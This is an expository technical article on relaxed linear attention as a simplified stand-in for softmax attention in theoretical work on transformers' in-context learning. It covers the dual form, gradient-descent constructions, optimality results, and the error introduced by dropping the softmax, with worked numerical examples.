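# Relaxed linear attention as a stand-in for softmax attention in theories of in-context learning

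## How does attention work, and what is the relaxed linear form?

Relaxed linear attention is a simplified version of attention, the operation by which a transformer (the neural network design behind most large language models) combines information from different parts of its input. It removes the softmax function and a constant scaling factor from the standard formula. Theorists adopted it because the simpler formula allows exact calculation. They use it mainly to study in-context learning, in which a model improves at a task by using examples in its input, with no change to its weights. It is less settled whether results about the simplified layer carry over to standard attention.

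A short prompt shows in-context learning at work:

> Review: A warm and funny film. Sentiment: Positive
>
> Review: Two hours I will never get back. Sentiment: Negative
>
> Review: The cast is a joy to watch. Sentiment:

The prompt contains no instruction, so a model that continues with "Positive" can rely only on the two solved examples to identify the task. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, used this template on film reviews. A GPT-style model with 1.3 billion parameters labelled 65.9% of the reviews correctly with no examples and 89.0% with up to 32 examples in the prompt. A model about twice the size improved from 60.9% to 91.3%. The team chose the best of seven random draws of examples using the same validation data, which inflates the figures somewhat, but the gain is large.

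### Queries, keys and values

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each token as a vector. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update a token, the layer compares its query with the keys of the tokens in its context, and these comparisons determine how much of each token's value goes into the output. In a language model, a mask limits the context to the current and earlier positions, so the last token of the film prompt can use information from both solved reviews, but not the reverse.

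One set of query, key and value matrices makes up a head. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. They ran eight heads side by side in each attention layer, with keys of 64 numbers each, and joined their outputs. They stacked six layers in each half of the network. The small feed-forward network that follows attention in every layer processes each position separately, so information passes between tokens only through attention. Anything a model picks up from the examples in a prompt therefore depends on attention, which is why theories of in-context learning concentrate on it, often on one head in one layer.

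### Scaling, exponentiating, normalising

Write q for the query of the token that the layer is updating, kᵢ and vᵢ for the keys and values of the L context tokens, and d for the number of entries in a key. Softmax attention is

output(q) = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ, with aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) and sᵢ = q·kᵢ / √d.

The number sᵢ is the score of token i, and aᵢ is its attention weight.

Scaling divides the raw dot product by √d. Exponentiating makes every score positive and turns differences between scores into ratios between weights, so a token whose score is one unit higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight, whatever the other scores are. Normalising divides by the total so that the weights sum to one. The output is then a weighted average of the values, so it stays within their range, and duplicating the whole context would not change it. Normalising also makes every weight depend on every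 score, which is a large part of why softmax attention is hard to analyse.

If d = 64 and three context tokens have raw dot products of 16, 8 and −8 with the query, scaling by 1/√d gives scores of 2, 1 and −1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which normalize to weights of roughly 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Without the scaling, the first token would get 99.97% of the weight, and the layer would do little more than copy one value.

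The choice of √d comes from a variance calculation, which Vaswani and colleagues gave in a footnote and *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) writes out in full. Suppose the entries of q and k are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The dot product is a sum of d terms, each the product of one entry of q and one entry of k. Such a term has mean 0, and its variance is the mean of the squared query entry times the mean of the squared key entry, or 1 × 1 = 1. Different terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

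Var(q·k) = d.

A typical dot product therefore has size √d, which is 8 when d = 64. Dividing by √d brings the variance back to 1 at any dimension.

Vaswani and colleagues scaled the dot products because they suspected that large ones push the softmax into regions where its gradients are tiny, which would slow learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) places this problem early in training, when large scores can put almost all the weight on a single token. The calculation behind the scaling factor assumes that the entries of the queries and keys are independent. This is reasonable for a layer with random initial weights, but not for a trained one, because training makes certain queries line up with certain keys. The scaling factor therefore gives the layer a sensible starting point but does not limit the scores that a trained model produces.

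### Deleting the softmax and the scaling factor

Dai and colleagues began with the standard formula for one head. With C for the matrix of all context tokens (the solved examples together with the text of the new question) and W_K and W_V for the key and value matrices, it is

F(q) = W_V C · softmax( (W_K C)ᵀ q / √d ).

"For ease of qualitative analysis", they removed the softmax and the scaling factor and called the result relaxed linear attention:

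F(q) ≈ W_V C (W_K C)ᵀ q = Σᵢ (q·kᵢ) vᵢ.

The relaxed form weights each value by its raw dot product, so the weights in the numerical example above become 16, 8 and −8. These weights can be negative and do not sum to one. A difference between two dot products remains a difference between their weights, whereas softmax turns it into a ratio. The output is linear in the query and a plain sum over tokens, so the contribution of the solved examples can be separated from that of the rest of the prompt. Dai and colleagues used this separation to rewrite attention to the examples as a gradient-descent update of a linear layer, an identity known as the dual form. They put an approximation sign between the softmax and linear formulas and did not estimate the error. They acknowledge in their limitations section that the mechanism of standard attention "may be more complex".

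Also in December 2022, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) independently dropped the softmax in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They called the omission their "first (and only) departure from the standard model" and credited the step to earlier work by Schlag and colleagues. Their version of the standard model already had no √d, which makes little difference in theory because the learned matrices can absorb a constant factor.

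The two groups used nearly the same formula for different purposes. Dai and colleagues used it to approximate pretrained GPT models, which contain a softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues mostly built and trained networks without a softmax, so for those networks the formula was not an approximation. A gap between linear and softmax attention therefore directly undermines the derivation in the Dai paper. The results on linear networks still hold, but the gap limits what they imply about other models.

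### Three things called linear attention

Much of the literature uses "linear attention" for yet another form, kernelised linear attention. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) uses this form to make transformers faster. Softmax attention compares every token with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the input length. The paper replaces the exponential with a product φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a feature map, a fixed function applied to both queries and keys. The sums over keys and values then no longer involve the query, so the layer can compute them once and reuse them, and computation grows only in proportion to the length. The paper's φ adds 1 to each positive entry and exponentiates each negative one, which keeps all weights positive. No finite-dimensional φ reproduces the exponential exactly. Kernelised linear attention keeps the normalising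 sum, and its output is still a weighted average.

Theory papers, for their part, often divide the relaxed sum by the prompt length L, the number of context tokens.

| Form | Output for query q | Sum of the weights | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | Σᵢ (q·kᵢ) vᵢ | Sum of the raw dot products | Exact analysis |
| Length-normalised | (1/L) Σᵢ (q·kᵢ) vᵢ | Average raw dot product | Exact analysis |
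| Kernelised | Σᵢ φ(q)·φ(kᵢ) vᵢ / Σⱼ φ(q)·φ(kⱼ) | Always 1 | Speed on long inputs |

Theoretical work on in-context learning usually uses the length-normalised form. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) use it in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, as do Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) keep the plain sum in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*. Ahn and colleagues remark that the division by prompt length is there "only for ease of notation". This is true when the prompt length L is fixed, because the learned matrices can absorb 1/L just as they can absorb 1/√d. But the division matters when prompt length varies. Without it, a relaxed layer with weights tuned to 20 regression examples will give answers about twice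 as large as they should be when it gets 40.

*Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the kernelised form from the one theorists study, and uses another variant that gives each token the weight 1 + score. This is the straight-line approximation to the exponential near zero. The 1 gives every token a baseline weight, which the relaxed form lacks.

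### The standard test task

Theorists also simplify the task. In in-context linear regression, the experimenter draws a random weight vector w for each prompt, draws inputs x₁ to xₙ, computes the labels yᵢ = w·xᵢ, and gives the model the n pairs along with a new input x. The model has to predict w·x. Because w is new for each prompt, the model can't store the answer in its own weights during training and has to compute it from the examples. Under Zhang and colleagues' formal definition, a model in-context learns a class of functions up to error η if long enough prompts bring its expected error on new prompts below any chosen level above η.

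Each example becomes a single token (xᵢ, yᵢ), containing the input and its label. The query token is (x, 0), with a zero in place of the unknown label, and the prediction appears in that slot after the layer updates the token. In most of their experiments, von Oswald and colleagues used inputs of 10 numbers, 10 examples per prompt and no noise, with new tasks at every training step. Ten noise-free equations generally determine ten unknowns, so the layer's prediction can be compared with an exact answer. Mahankali and colleagues add random noise to the labels.

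This token format joins each input to its label, which ordinary text does not do. When von Oswald and colleagues supplied inputs and labels as separate tokens, a two-layer network still learned the task, apparently by using its first layer to copy each label next to its input. But they could not get the network to train until they restored the softmax in that first layer. The usual format makes this copying unnecessary, and so removes the step that needed softmax in this experiment.

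The standard yardstick on this task is the one-step gradient descent predictor: fit a linear model to the prompt's examples by taking a single gradient step from zero weights, then use it on x. The squared-error loss of a candidate weight vector u and its gradient are

R(u) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (u·xᵢ − yᵢ)² and ∇R(u) = (1/n) Σᵢ (u·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

At u = 0 the gradient is −(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ. A step of size η against it gives u₁ = (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, and the prediction is

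ŷ = u₁·x = (η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x).

Apart from the factor η, this is length-normalised linear attention with the inputs as keys, the labels as values and the new input as the query. Researchers pair this layer with this task because of this match.

For example, suppose the rule is w = (2, −1) and the examples are x₁ = (1, 0) with label 2 and x₂ = (0, 1) with label −1. With η = 2, the single step recovers w exactly, and the predictor returns the correct answer, 4, for the new input (2, 0). Softmax attention with the same keys, values and query returns about 1.41. Its output cannot exceed 2, the larger label, for any query unless the value matrix rescales the labels.

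One step of gradient descent is not always this accurate. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the inputs have covariance matrix Λ (the table of variances and correlations among their entries), then with many examples and η = 1 the prediction approaches x·Λw, which differs from the target x·w unless Λ is the identity. Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies the step by a fixed matrix, and if that matrix is the inverse of Λ, the prediction approaches x·w.

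### What the proxy has to match

A theorem about linear attention implies nothing about softmax attention without a further claim connecting the two. This claim can take three forms, each of which needs different evidence.

One claim is that softmax and linear attention layers return nearly the same vector when given the same weights and prompt. Boursier and Boyer (2025), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, prove a version of this for long prompts of random tokens.

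Another possible claim is that the softmax and linear layers learn the same algorithm. Testing this means training each layer separately and checking whether both end up computing the same predictor, such as one step of gradient descent. The two layers could do so with quite different weights. They could also produce similar outputs at some shared setting of the weights, yet learn different algorithms when trained.

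The remaining claim is that the two layers train in the same way, with losses that fall at similar rates, stall in similar places and respond similarly to the choice of optimiser. Ahn and colleagues cite evidence that common optimisers behave much the same on linear transformers doing regression as on practical transformers learning language, and suggest that the linear case may be a good proxy for the practical one. Similar outputs would not be enough to show this, because training follows gradients, and two functions can have similar values but different slopes. Boursier and Boyer therefore prove a separate bound on the gradients before they transfer any result about training.

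These claims are often made together. In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) defends the use of linear attention in one short argument, citing its good performance on regression, its capacity to represent learning algorithms and its training dynamics, which are similar to those of softmax attention. Each point has some support. But part of the evidence on dynamics is that the optimiser Adam beats plain stochastic gradient descent on both kinds of network. We can't tell from that which algorithm either network learns.

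## What can be proved about in-context learning once the softmax is gone?

Without the softmax, an attention layer applies a sum of outer products to its query. Gradient descent also changes the weights of a linear layer by a sum of outer products, and the results in this area build on this similarity. The simplest result is an identity that holds for every linear attention layer, trained or untrained. Theorems about which weights training on in-context regression gives a linear attention layer are harder to prove but support much stronger conclusions.

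### The dual form

Take a linear layer that turns an input x into Wx, and train it by gradient descent. At step t the layer receives an input xₜ and returns Wxₜ. Let gₜ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is the outer product gₜxₜᵀ, a matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th entry of gₜ times the b-th entry of xₜ. A step with learning rate η therefore adds eₜxₜᵀ to the weights, where eₜ = −ηgₜ is called the error signal. After T steps from initial weights W₀,

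W = W₀ + Σₜ eₜ xₜᵀ.

Applying this matrix to a new input x gives

Wx = W₀x + (Σₜ eₜ xₜᵀ) x

= W₀x + Σₜ eₜ (xₜᵀ x)

= W₀x + Σₜ (xₜ·x) eₜ.

The final sum is relaxed linear attention, with the past inputs as keys, the error signals as values and the new input as the query.

Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, prove the identity in this form. They stress that the mathematics dates from 1964, when Aizerman and colleagues published it for the perceptron, an early one-layer classifier. The identity is exact for any linear layer inside a deep network, because the rest of the network and the choice of loss affect only the error signals. Irie and colleagues used it to find which training examples a network draws on when it processes a test input. If a test input is orthogonal to every training input, all the dot products are zero and the layer returns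 W₀x, the same output it would have given before training.

The derivation depends on linearity when it moves x inside the sum and regroups the product, a step that works because the weight on each eₜ is a linear function of x. No fixed matrix W acting on x can reproduce softmax attention, because doubling x doubles Wx but does not generally double a softmax average.

### Demonstrations as a weight update

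Dai and colleagues ran this derivation in reverse, from attention to a weight update. Write X′ for the representations of the demonstration tokens (the solved examples) and X for those of the new question's tokens. Relaxed linear attention over both is

W_V X (W_K X)ᵀ q + W_V X′ (W_K X′)ᵀ q = (W_ZSL + ΔW_ICL) q.

The first matrix, W_ZSL = W_V X (W_K X)ᵀ, is what remains when the prompt contains no demonstrations, a setting known as zero-shot learning. The second contains the demonstrations' whole contribution:

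ΔW_ICL = Σᵢ (W_V x′ᵢ)(W_K x′ᵢ)ᵀ.

Without the softmax, attention multiplies the query by a matrix that splits into two parts, one from the demonstration tokens and one from the other tokens in the prompt. Each demonstration token adds the outer product of its value and its key to this matrix, just as each training example adds eₜxₜᵀ to the weights of a linear layer. Softmax attention can't be split this way because both groups of tokens share one denominator.

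The name W_ZSL is strictly accurate only in the first layer. By the second layer, the question's tokens have attended to the demonstrations, so both X and q differ from their zero-shot values.

Dai and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is a kind of implicit finetuning, and called the demonstration values "meta-gradients", by analogy with the error signals. For comparison, they wrote the output of a layer after explicit training of W_K and W_V as (W_ZSL + ΔW_FT)q. Multiplying out their formula gives

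ΔW_FT = ΔW_V XXᵀ W_Kᵀ + W_V XXᵀ ΔW_Kᵀ + ΔW_V XXᵀ ΔW_Kᵀ.

Every term here contains the question's tokens X, while ΔW_ICL is built from the demonstration tokens alone. The two updates appear in the same place in the formula but have different structures, so there is no algebraic reason to expect similar values. Dai and colleagues therefore relied on experiments with pretrained GPT models to argue that the updates are similar.

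### Every linear attention layer has a dual form

The dual form does not show that a model is optimising anything useful. The general proposition that Irie and colleagues prove first holds for arbitrary keys and values, including those of a layer with random weights. It is also easy to write down a loss that fits. For any values vᵢ and keys kᵢ, let

ℓ(W) = −Σᵢ vᵢ·(W kᵢ).

The gradient of this loss is −Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ, so one step of size 1 adds Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ to the weights, which is the update in the dual form. But unless that update is zero, the loss has no minimum, because moving W further in the direction of the update always lowers it. The loss also need not depend on the labels in the prompt. Every linear attention layer therefore takes a gradient step on some loss, even a layer that ignores the task.

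For a squared-error loss, the error signal for an example (xᵢ, yᵢ) is proportional to yᵢ − Wxᵢ, the part of the label that the current weights W do not predict. A value in an attention layer is a fixed linear function of a single token. It can equal this error signal only if the token contains both xᵢ and yᵢ (or just yᵢ when W is zero) and the value matrix combines them correctly. Whether an attention layer does gradient descent on a squared-error loss therefore depends on the layer's own weights.

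### Weights that perform one gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues wrote down suitable weights. They start from tokens (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a linear model with initial weights W₀, and set the layer's matrices as follows:

- The key and query matrices copy the input and erase the label, so token i has key (xᵢ, 0).
- The value matrix erases the input and computes the prediction error, so token i has value (0, W₀xᵢ − yᵢ).
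- An output matrix, which acts on the result of the head, multiplies everything by η/n.

The layer then adds the following to the label slot of any token j:

(η/n) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ·xⱼ) = −ΔW xⱼ,

where ΔW is the weight change from one gradient step on the squared error over the n examples. The query token starts with −W₀x in its label slot and ends with −(W₀ + ΔW)x. Flipping the sign gives the prediction of the updated model.

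Suppose the rule is w = (2, −1) and the examples are x₁ = (1, 0) with label 2 and x₂ = (1, 1) with label 1. Take W₀ = 0 and η = 1. The new input is x = (1, 2), whose correct label is 0. The values are −2 and −1 in the label slot, and the keys' dot products with the query are 1 and 3. The layer adds ½(−2·1 − 1·3) = −2.5, and the prediction is its negative, 2.5. Doing the gradient step directly gives the weights ½[2·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1)] = (1.5, 0.5), so the prediction for x is again 1.5 + 1 = 2.5.

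The layer also changes the examples' labels from 2 and 1 to 0.5 and −1, the errors that remain after the first gradient step. A second layer with the same weights uses these errors to bring the prediction to 1.25, as a second gradient step would. K such layers therefore perform K steps, provided the query token is kept out of the keys and values, as it is in this construction.

### What a trained linear layer computes

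The construction proves that a linear layer can perform gradient descent. To test whether training produces such a layer, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer on their usual prompts of 10 examples in 10 dimensions, with input entries drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They compared it with a layer built by hand from the construction, with W₀ = 0 and a learning rate chosen to minimise the average loss over 10,000 tasks.

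On 10,000 validation tasks, the two layers had the same loss and almost identical predictions. Their sensitivities, meaning the derivatives of the predictions with respect to the query input, also agreed closely. For a linear predictor, the sensitivity equals the weight vector that the layer has inferred from the prompt.

The team also compared the weights. The product of the key and query matrices can grow by any factor without changing the output, as long as the product of the value and output matrices shrinks by the same factor. After the team corrected for this, the trained matrices matched the construction. A layer with weights halfway between the trained and constructed ones also had the same loss.

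They then tested the layer on inputs from a wider range than it was trained on. Gradient descent gets worse quickly under this change because its learning rate suits the original range, and the trained layer got worse in the same way. This is stronger evidence than agreement on familiar inputs, because a layer that had learned a more robust method, such as least squares, would have kept its accuracy. The match requires varied training data. When the researchers reused small fixed sets of tasks in training, the smallest containing 128, the layer failed to align with gradient descent, but with more than 2,048 tasks it aligned almost perfectly.

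### The best single layer

Three groups proved in 2023 that this experimental outcome is not a coincidence. In the table, N(0, Λ) is a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Λ, I is the identity matrix, and Γ is a corrected version of Λ that depends on the prompt length.

| Work | Inputs | Rule w | Label noise | Result for one linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | N(0, Λ) | N(0, I) | None | One step preconditioned by Γ⁻¹ attains the lowest loss |
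| Mahankali and colleagues | N(0, I) | N(0, I) | Gaussian | Every optimal layer performs one plain step |
| Mahankali and colleagues | N(0, Λ) | N(0, Λ⁻¹) | Gaussian | Every optimal layer performs one step preconditioned by Λ⁻¹ |
| Zhang, Frei and Bartlett | N(0, Λ) | N(0, I) | None | Training from a suitable start reaches the Γ⁻¹ solution |

All of these results assume a single head, tokens that join each input to its label, and a loss averaged over infinitely many prompts.

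A short calculation shows where Γ comes from. Let S = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ be the covariance of the inputs in one prompt. With noise-free labels, a gradient step preconditioned by a matrix A predicts x·ASw, while the target is x·w. Setting the derivative of the expected squared error with respect to A to zero gives

A E[S²] = E[S].

For Gaussian inputs, E[S] = Λ and E[S²] = (1 + 1/n)Λ² + (tr Λ/n)Λ, where tr Λ is the sum of the input variances. Solving for A gives

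A = Γ⁻¹, with Γ = (1 + 1/n)Λ + (tr Λ/n) I.

This calculation finds the best preconditioner, and Ahn and colleagues proved that no other setting of the layer's weights does better. With long prompts, Γ approaches Λ and the step fully corrects for differences in variance. With short prompts, the second term weakens the correction. Suppose two input entries have variances 1 and 0.01. The exact inverse would multiply the second direction by 100, but the optimal layer multiplies it by only about 16 for prompts of 20 examples, and by about 95 for prompts of 2,000. Ahn and colleagues compare this term to a regulariser, a penalty that stops a model from fitting too closely to limited data. The term does not appear in the third row of the table because there the rule's covariance, Λ⁻¹, compensates for the inputs' covariance.

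Mahankali and colleagues first rewrote the loss as a constant plus the average squared distance between the weight vector implied by the layer and the solution of ridge regression, the best possible predictor for this noisy task. A single linear layer cannot match ridge regression exactly, because that requires inverting a matrix built from the prompt's inputs. But the data distribution stays the same if all the labels change sign or all the inputs rotate together. Mahankali and colleagues used these symmetries to show that replacing the ridge solution in the loss with a single gradient step, η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, changes the loss only by a constant, so the layer that performs this step is optimal.

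The same argument works for some nonlinear targets. Mahankali and colleagues let the labels come from a random function, such as a deep network with random weights, if its distribution has the same two symmetries. The optimal linear layer still performs one gradient step on a linear regression loss, even though no linear rule generated the labels. The form of the algorithm therefore comes largely from the architecture, so finding gradient descent in a linear layer is weak evidence that gradient descent suits the task.

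An optimal layer can also predict badly. For noise-free labels and inputs with identity covariance, substituting the optimal A into the expected error shows that the layer leaves a fraction (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) of the label variance unexplained, where d is here the input dimension. With 10 examples in 10 dimensions, that is 11/21, or about 52%, even though such a prompt determines the rule exactly.

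### Reaching the optimum by training

The loss here is non-convex, so gradient descent might get stuck before reaching the optimum. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, converges to the Γ⁻¹ solution under certain starting conditions. The weights must start small, with every part that the final solution does not use set to zero and the remaining parts balanced in size. They left other starting points to future work.

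Their result also shows that when a layer trained on prompts of N examples receives a prompt of M examples, its excess error has one part proportional to 1/M and another proportional to 1/N². The second part remains however long the new prompt is, because Γ was fixed during training. For d-dimensional inputs with identity covariance, the predictions approach N/(N + d + 1) times the correct value as M grows. A layer trained on 20 examples in 10 dimensions would level off at 20/31, or about 65%, of the correct value.

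The fixed preconditioner also explains the failure on inputs outside the training range. A layer trained on long prompts predicts roughly x·Λ⁻¹Sw. If every input in a test prompt is twice as large as in training, S is four times as large, and the prediction is about four times too big. Changing the rule w does not cause this error. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett show that when the labels do not follow a linear rule, the layer's error approaches that of the best linear predictor if both N and M are large and the inputs keep their training distribution.

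Later convergence proofs extend the approach to other tasks but still use linear attention. *How Transformers Learn In-Context Recall Tasks?* (2025) proves convergence for a one-layer model that learns to recall information from its prompt. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) does so for learning from rewards, but only when training starts near an optimal solution. It lists the extension to softmax as an open problem.

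### More layers

Deeper linear networks do better than plain gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a trained network of K linear layers generally had a lower loss than K gradient steps. A variant that they named GD++ described its behaviour well. At each step, GD++ updates the labels as before and also transforms the inputs:

xⱼ ← (I − γXXᵀ) xⱼ, where XXᵀ = Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ

and γ is a learned number. The benefit comes from evening out the directions in the data. Plain gradient descent uses one learning rate everywhere, so it has to take steps small enough for the directions in which the inputs vary most, and progress in the others is slow. If XXᵀ has strength λ in some direction (an eigenvalue, in mathematical terms), the transformation changes it to λ(1 − γλ)². In prompts of 25 examples, the researchers measured strengths from 0.097 to 7.7, and a trained two-layer network had γ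 ≈ 0.099. By the formula, the new strengths lie between about 0.095 and 1.5, which cuts the ratio of largest to smallest from about 80 to 16.

Two layers with shared weights matched GD++ closely, and averaging their weights with those of the construction preserved the loss. For five layers with separate weights, the predictions still agreed almost perfectly with those of GD++ once the researchers had tuned a learning rate and a γ for each layer, but averaging the weights raised the loss. The evidence that the deeper network runs the same algorithm is therefore mostly behavioural.

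The theory is weaker here too. Ahn and colleagues considered networks of any depth, but required certain blocks of the weight matrices to be zero. They proved that the weights that perform a preconditioned form of GD++ include points where the gradient of the loss is arbitrarily close to zero. Training could settle near such a point, but that point need not be the global minimum, and they showed that the loss can have several critical points. In their experiments, three-layer networks on five-dimensional inputs converged to these weights, with a loss close to zero.

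### When the tasks have something in common

The optimality theorems assume that the rule w averages to zero across tasks. Real tasks often share structure, which *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (Zhang, Wu and Bartlett, 2024) models by giving w a non-zero mean β*. The natural predictor then starts its gradient step from β* instead of zero, so it begins with the prediction β*·x and corrects it using the examples.

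A linear attention layer cannot add β*·x directly. The skip connection adds a token's old content to the layer's output, but the query's label slot holds only a zero, and the rest of the output is a sum over examples. The layer can use that sum to estimate β*·x, but the estimate varies with the inputs in the prompt. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett proved that the resulting extra error is at least 2/(3(n + 1)) times the average of (β*·x)², whatever the layer's weights.

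Their remedy was to add a linear feed-forward stage after attention, which can use the query's input x to add β*·x. They proved that the best such block performs exactly one preconditioned gradient step from β*. If the noise is not too small relative to the signal, the block's error is also within a constant factor of the Bayes risk, the lowest average error that any predictor can reach. Their convergence proof covers only gradient flow on β and the preconditioner directly, which is easier than training all the matrices of the block.

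The missing stage can increase the error substantially. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett ran an experiment with 40 noise-free examples in 20 dimensions, identity covariances and every entry of β* equal to 10. For this setting, their formulas give the best linear block an error of about 6.9 and a lone linear attention layer an error at least 32.5 higher. A predictor that knew β* and always answered β*·x, ignoring the examples, would have an error of 20, which is lower than that of attention alone.

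The experiment used six-layer GPT-2 models with softmax, which these theorems do not cover. With a zero mean, the loss was 0.003 with the feed-forward stages and 0.024 without them. With the shared β*, it was 0.013 with them and 8.871 without them. Removing the feed-forward stages thus hurt the softmax models in the same situation, although their six attention layers still did better than a single linear layer could.

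## What error does each omission introduce?

Applying a theorem about linear attention to a softmax layer means ignoring some terms of the softmax formula. A series expansion shows which terms these are and when they are large.

### The softmax weights as a series

Write s̄ for the average score of the L context tokens. Subtracting the same number from every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, because the numerator and the denominator shrink by the same factor. So

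aᵢ = exp(sᵢ − s̄) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − s̄).

If every score lies close to the average, exp(sᵢ − s̄) is about 1 + (sᵢ − s̄) + ½(sᵢ − s̄)². Adding this up over the tokens gives L[1 + ½var(s)], where var(s) is the variance of the scores within the prompt. The middle terms cancel because deviations from an average sum to zero. Dividing and keeping everything up to second order gives

aᵢ ≈ (1/L) [1 + (sᵢ − s̄) + ½((sᵢ − s̄)² − var(s))].

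*ZeroS* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) starts from this expansion to design a faster attention layer, and *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers* (2025) proves the first-order part as a lemma. The expansion is as accurate for scores of 50.1, 50 and 49.9 as for 0.1, 0 and −0.1, because only the spread of the scores has to be small.

Multiplying the weights by the values and adding up gives the output. With v̄ for the average value and k̄ for the average key,

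output ≈ v̄ + (1/(L√d)) Σᵢ (q·(kᵢ − k̄)) vᵢ + second-order terms.

To first order, then, softmax attention returns the mean of the values plus the covariance between scores and values across the prompt. The relaxed form is Σᵢ (q·kᵢ) vᵢ, which differs in four ways:

- It lacks the average value v̄, which softmax returns when all scores are equal.
- It uses the raw keys, where softmax in effect subtracts their average first.
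- It lacks the factor 1/(L√d). For a head with d = 64 and 1,000 context tokens, this alone makes the sum 8,000 times as large as in the expansion.
- It has no second-order or higher terms.

The least obvious omission is the centring of the keys. *Don't Read Everything* (2026) derives the centring from the logarithm of the softmax denominator as a function of the query q. At q = 0, the gradient of this function is the average key k̄, and its curvature is the covariance matrix of the keys. When the values equal the keys, the softmax output is exactly the gradient at q, so for a small query it is approximately k̄ plus the covariance matrix times q (leaving out √d). The relaxed form instead multiplies q by Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ, which is L times the covariance matrix plus L times k̄k̄ᵀ. If the keys have a large component in common, the second term can be much larger than the first, and the output then mostly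 reflects what the tokens share.

### Three tokens

When three context tokens have keys 1, 0 and −1 and values 1, 0 and 0, the softmax output is the weight of the first token. The scaling factor has no effect because d = 1.

| Query | Softmax | First-order expansion | Second-order expansion | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 1.333 | 1.833 | 3 |
| −3 | 0.002 | −0.667 | −0.167 | −3 |

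At q = 0.1, the first-order expansion is correct to three decimals, but the relaxed form is far off. Nearly all of the relaxed form's error comes from omitting the average value and the factor 1/L. Dividing 0.1 by 3 and adding the average value, 1/3, gives 0.367. At q = 3 and q = −3, restoring the average and the factor doesn't correct the error, because the expansion itself fails. The softmax output has levelled off near 1 or 0, while the expansion continues to change linearly with q.

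Centring has no effect in the table because these keys average zero. If we add 5 to each key, giving 6, 5 and 4, all the scores for a given query rise by the same amount, so the softmax output doesn't change. But the relaxed output at q = 0.1 rises from 0.1 to 0.6, and dividing by 3 and adding 1/3 now gives 0.533 instead of 0.367.

Duplicating the prompt, so that each of the three tokens appears twice, isolates the effect of omitting the factor 1/L. Softmax still returns 0.367 at q = 0.1, because its numerator and denominator both double. The relaxed output goes from 0.1 to 0.2.

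Adding terms does not make the expansion accurate when scores are widely spread. In the table, the second-order term makes the answer at q = 3 worse. *HLA* (2026) gives a more extreme example, using the series for the exponential before normalisation. Softmax gives a token with score +3 about 8,000 times as much weight as a token with score −6. The second-order polynomial instead gives the −6 token 1.5 times as much weight as the +3 token, and the fourth-order polynomial gives it 1.9 times as much, because even powers grow as scores become more negative.

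### What learned weights can make up for

A linear layer trained from scratch only needs some setting of its weights that makes up for the omitted factor, even if it doesn't match softmax at the same weights. Such a setting always exists for √d, and it exists for 1/L as long as all prompts have the same length.

The average value is harder to restore. At q = 0 the relaxed output is zero whatever the key and value matrices are, whereas softmax returns the average value v̄. One remedy is to give every query and every key an extra entry that is always 1, which raises each raw dot product by 1 and adds the sum of the values to the output. But the tokens (x, y) of the standard test task contain no constant entry, and von Oswald and colleagues leave out the bias terms that could create one. Duranthon and colleagues analyse a variant with weight 1 + score, which includes the constant but still lacks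 the centring. They point out that this variant is strictly more expressive than the plain form, which uses the score alone. The variant can approximate the plain form because large scores combined with small values make the constant negligible, but the plain form cannot approximate the variant.

In general, no choice of weights lets a single relaxed layer reproduce the centring. The missing term is proportional to (q·k̄)v̄, which when expanded includes products of one context token's key with another's value, but the layer only sums contributions that each involve one context token. With constant entries, it could subtract a fixed vector from all keys, but this helps only if the average key is the same in every prompt.

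Both errors may be larger outside the regression task. In that task the inputs have mean zero, so in a long prompt the average key and the average label are both close to zero, and omitting them changes little. There is no comparable reason to expect this of the tokens in a text. Some theory papers drop the centring without assuming that the inputs have mean zero. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) replaces softmax attention by XXᵀX, where X is the matrix of tokens, and drops the centring because it "does not affect relative similarities". Centring does leave the differences between weights unchanged, but dropping it still changes the output unless the values average zero. The paper gives an approximation error of order ‖XXᵀ‖²/d, which is the size of the second-order terms. The centring term is first order in the scores, so it can be much larger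 than the stated error when scores are small.

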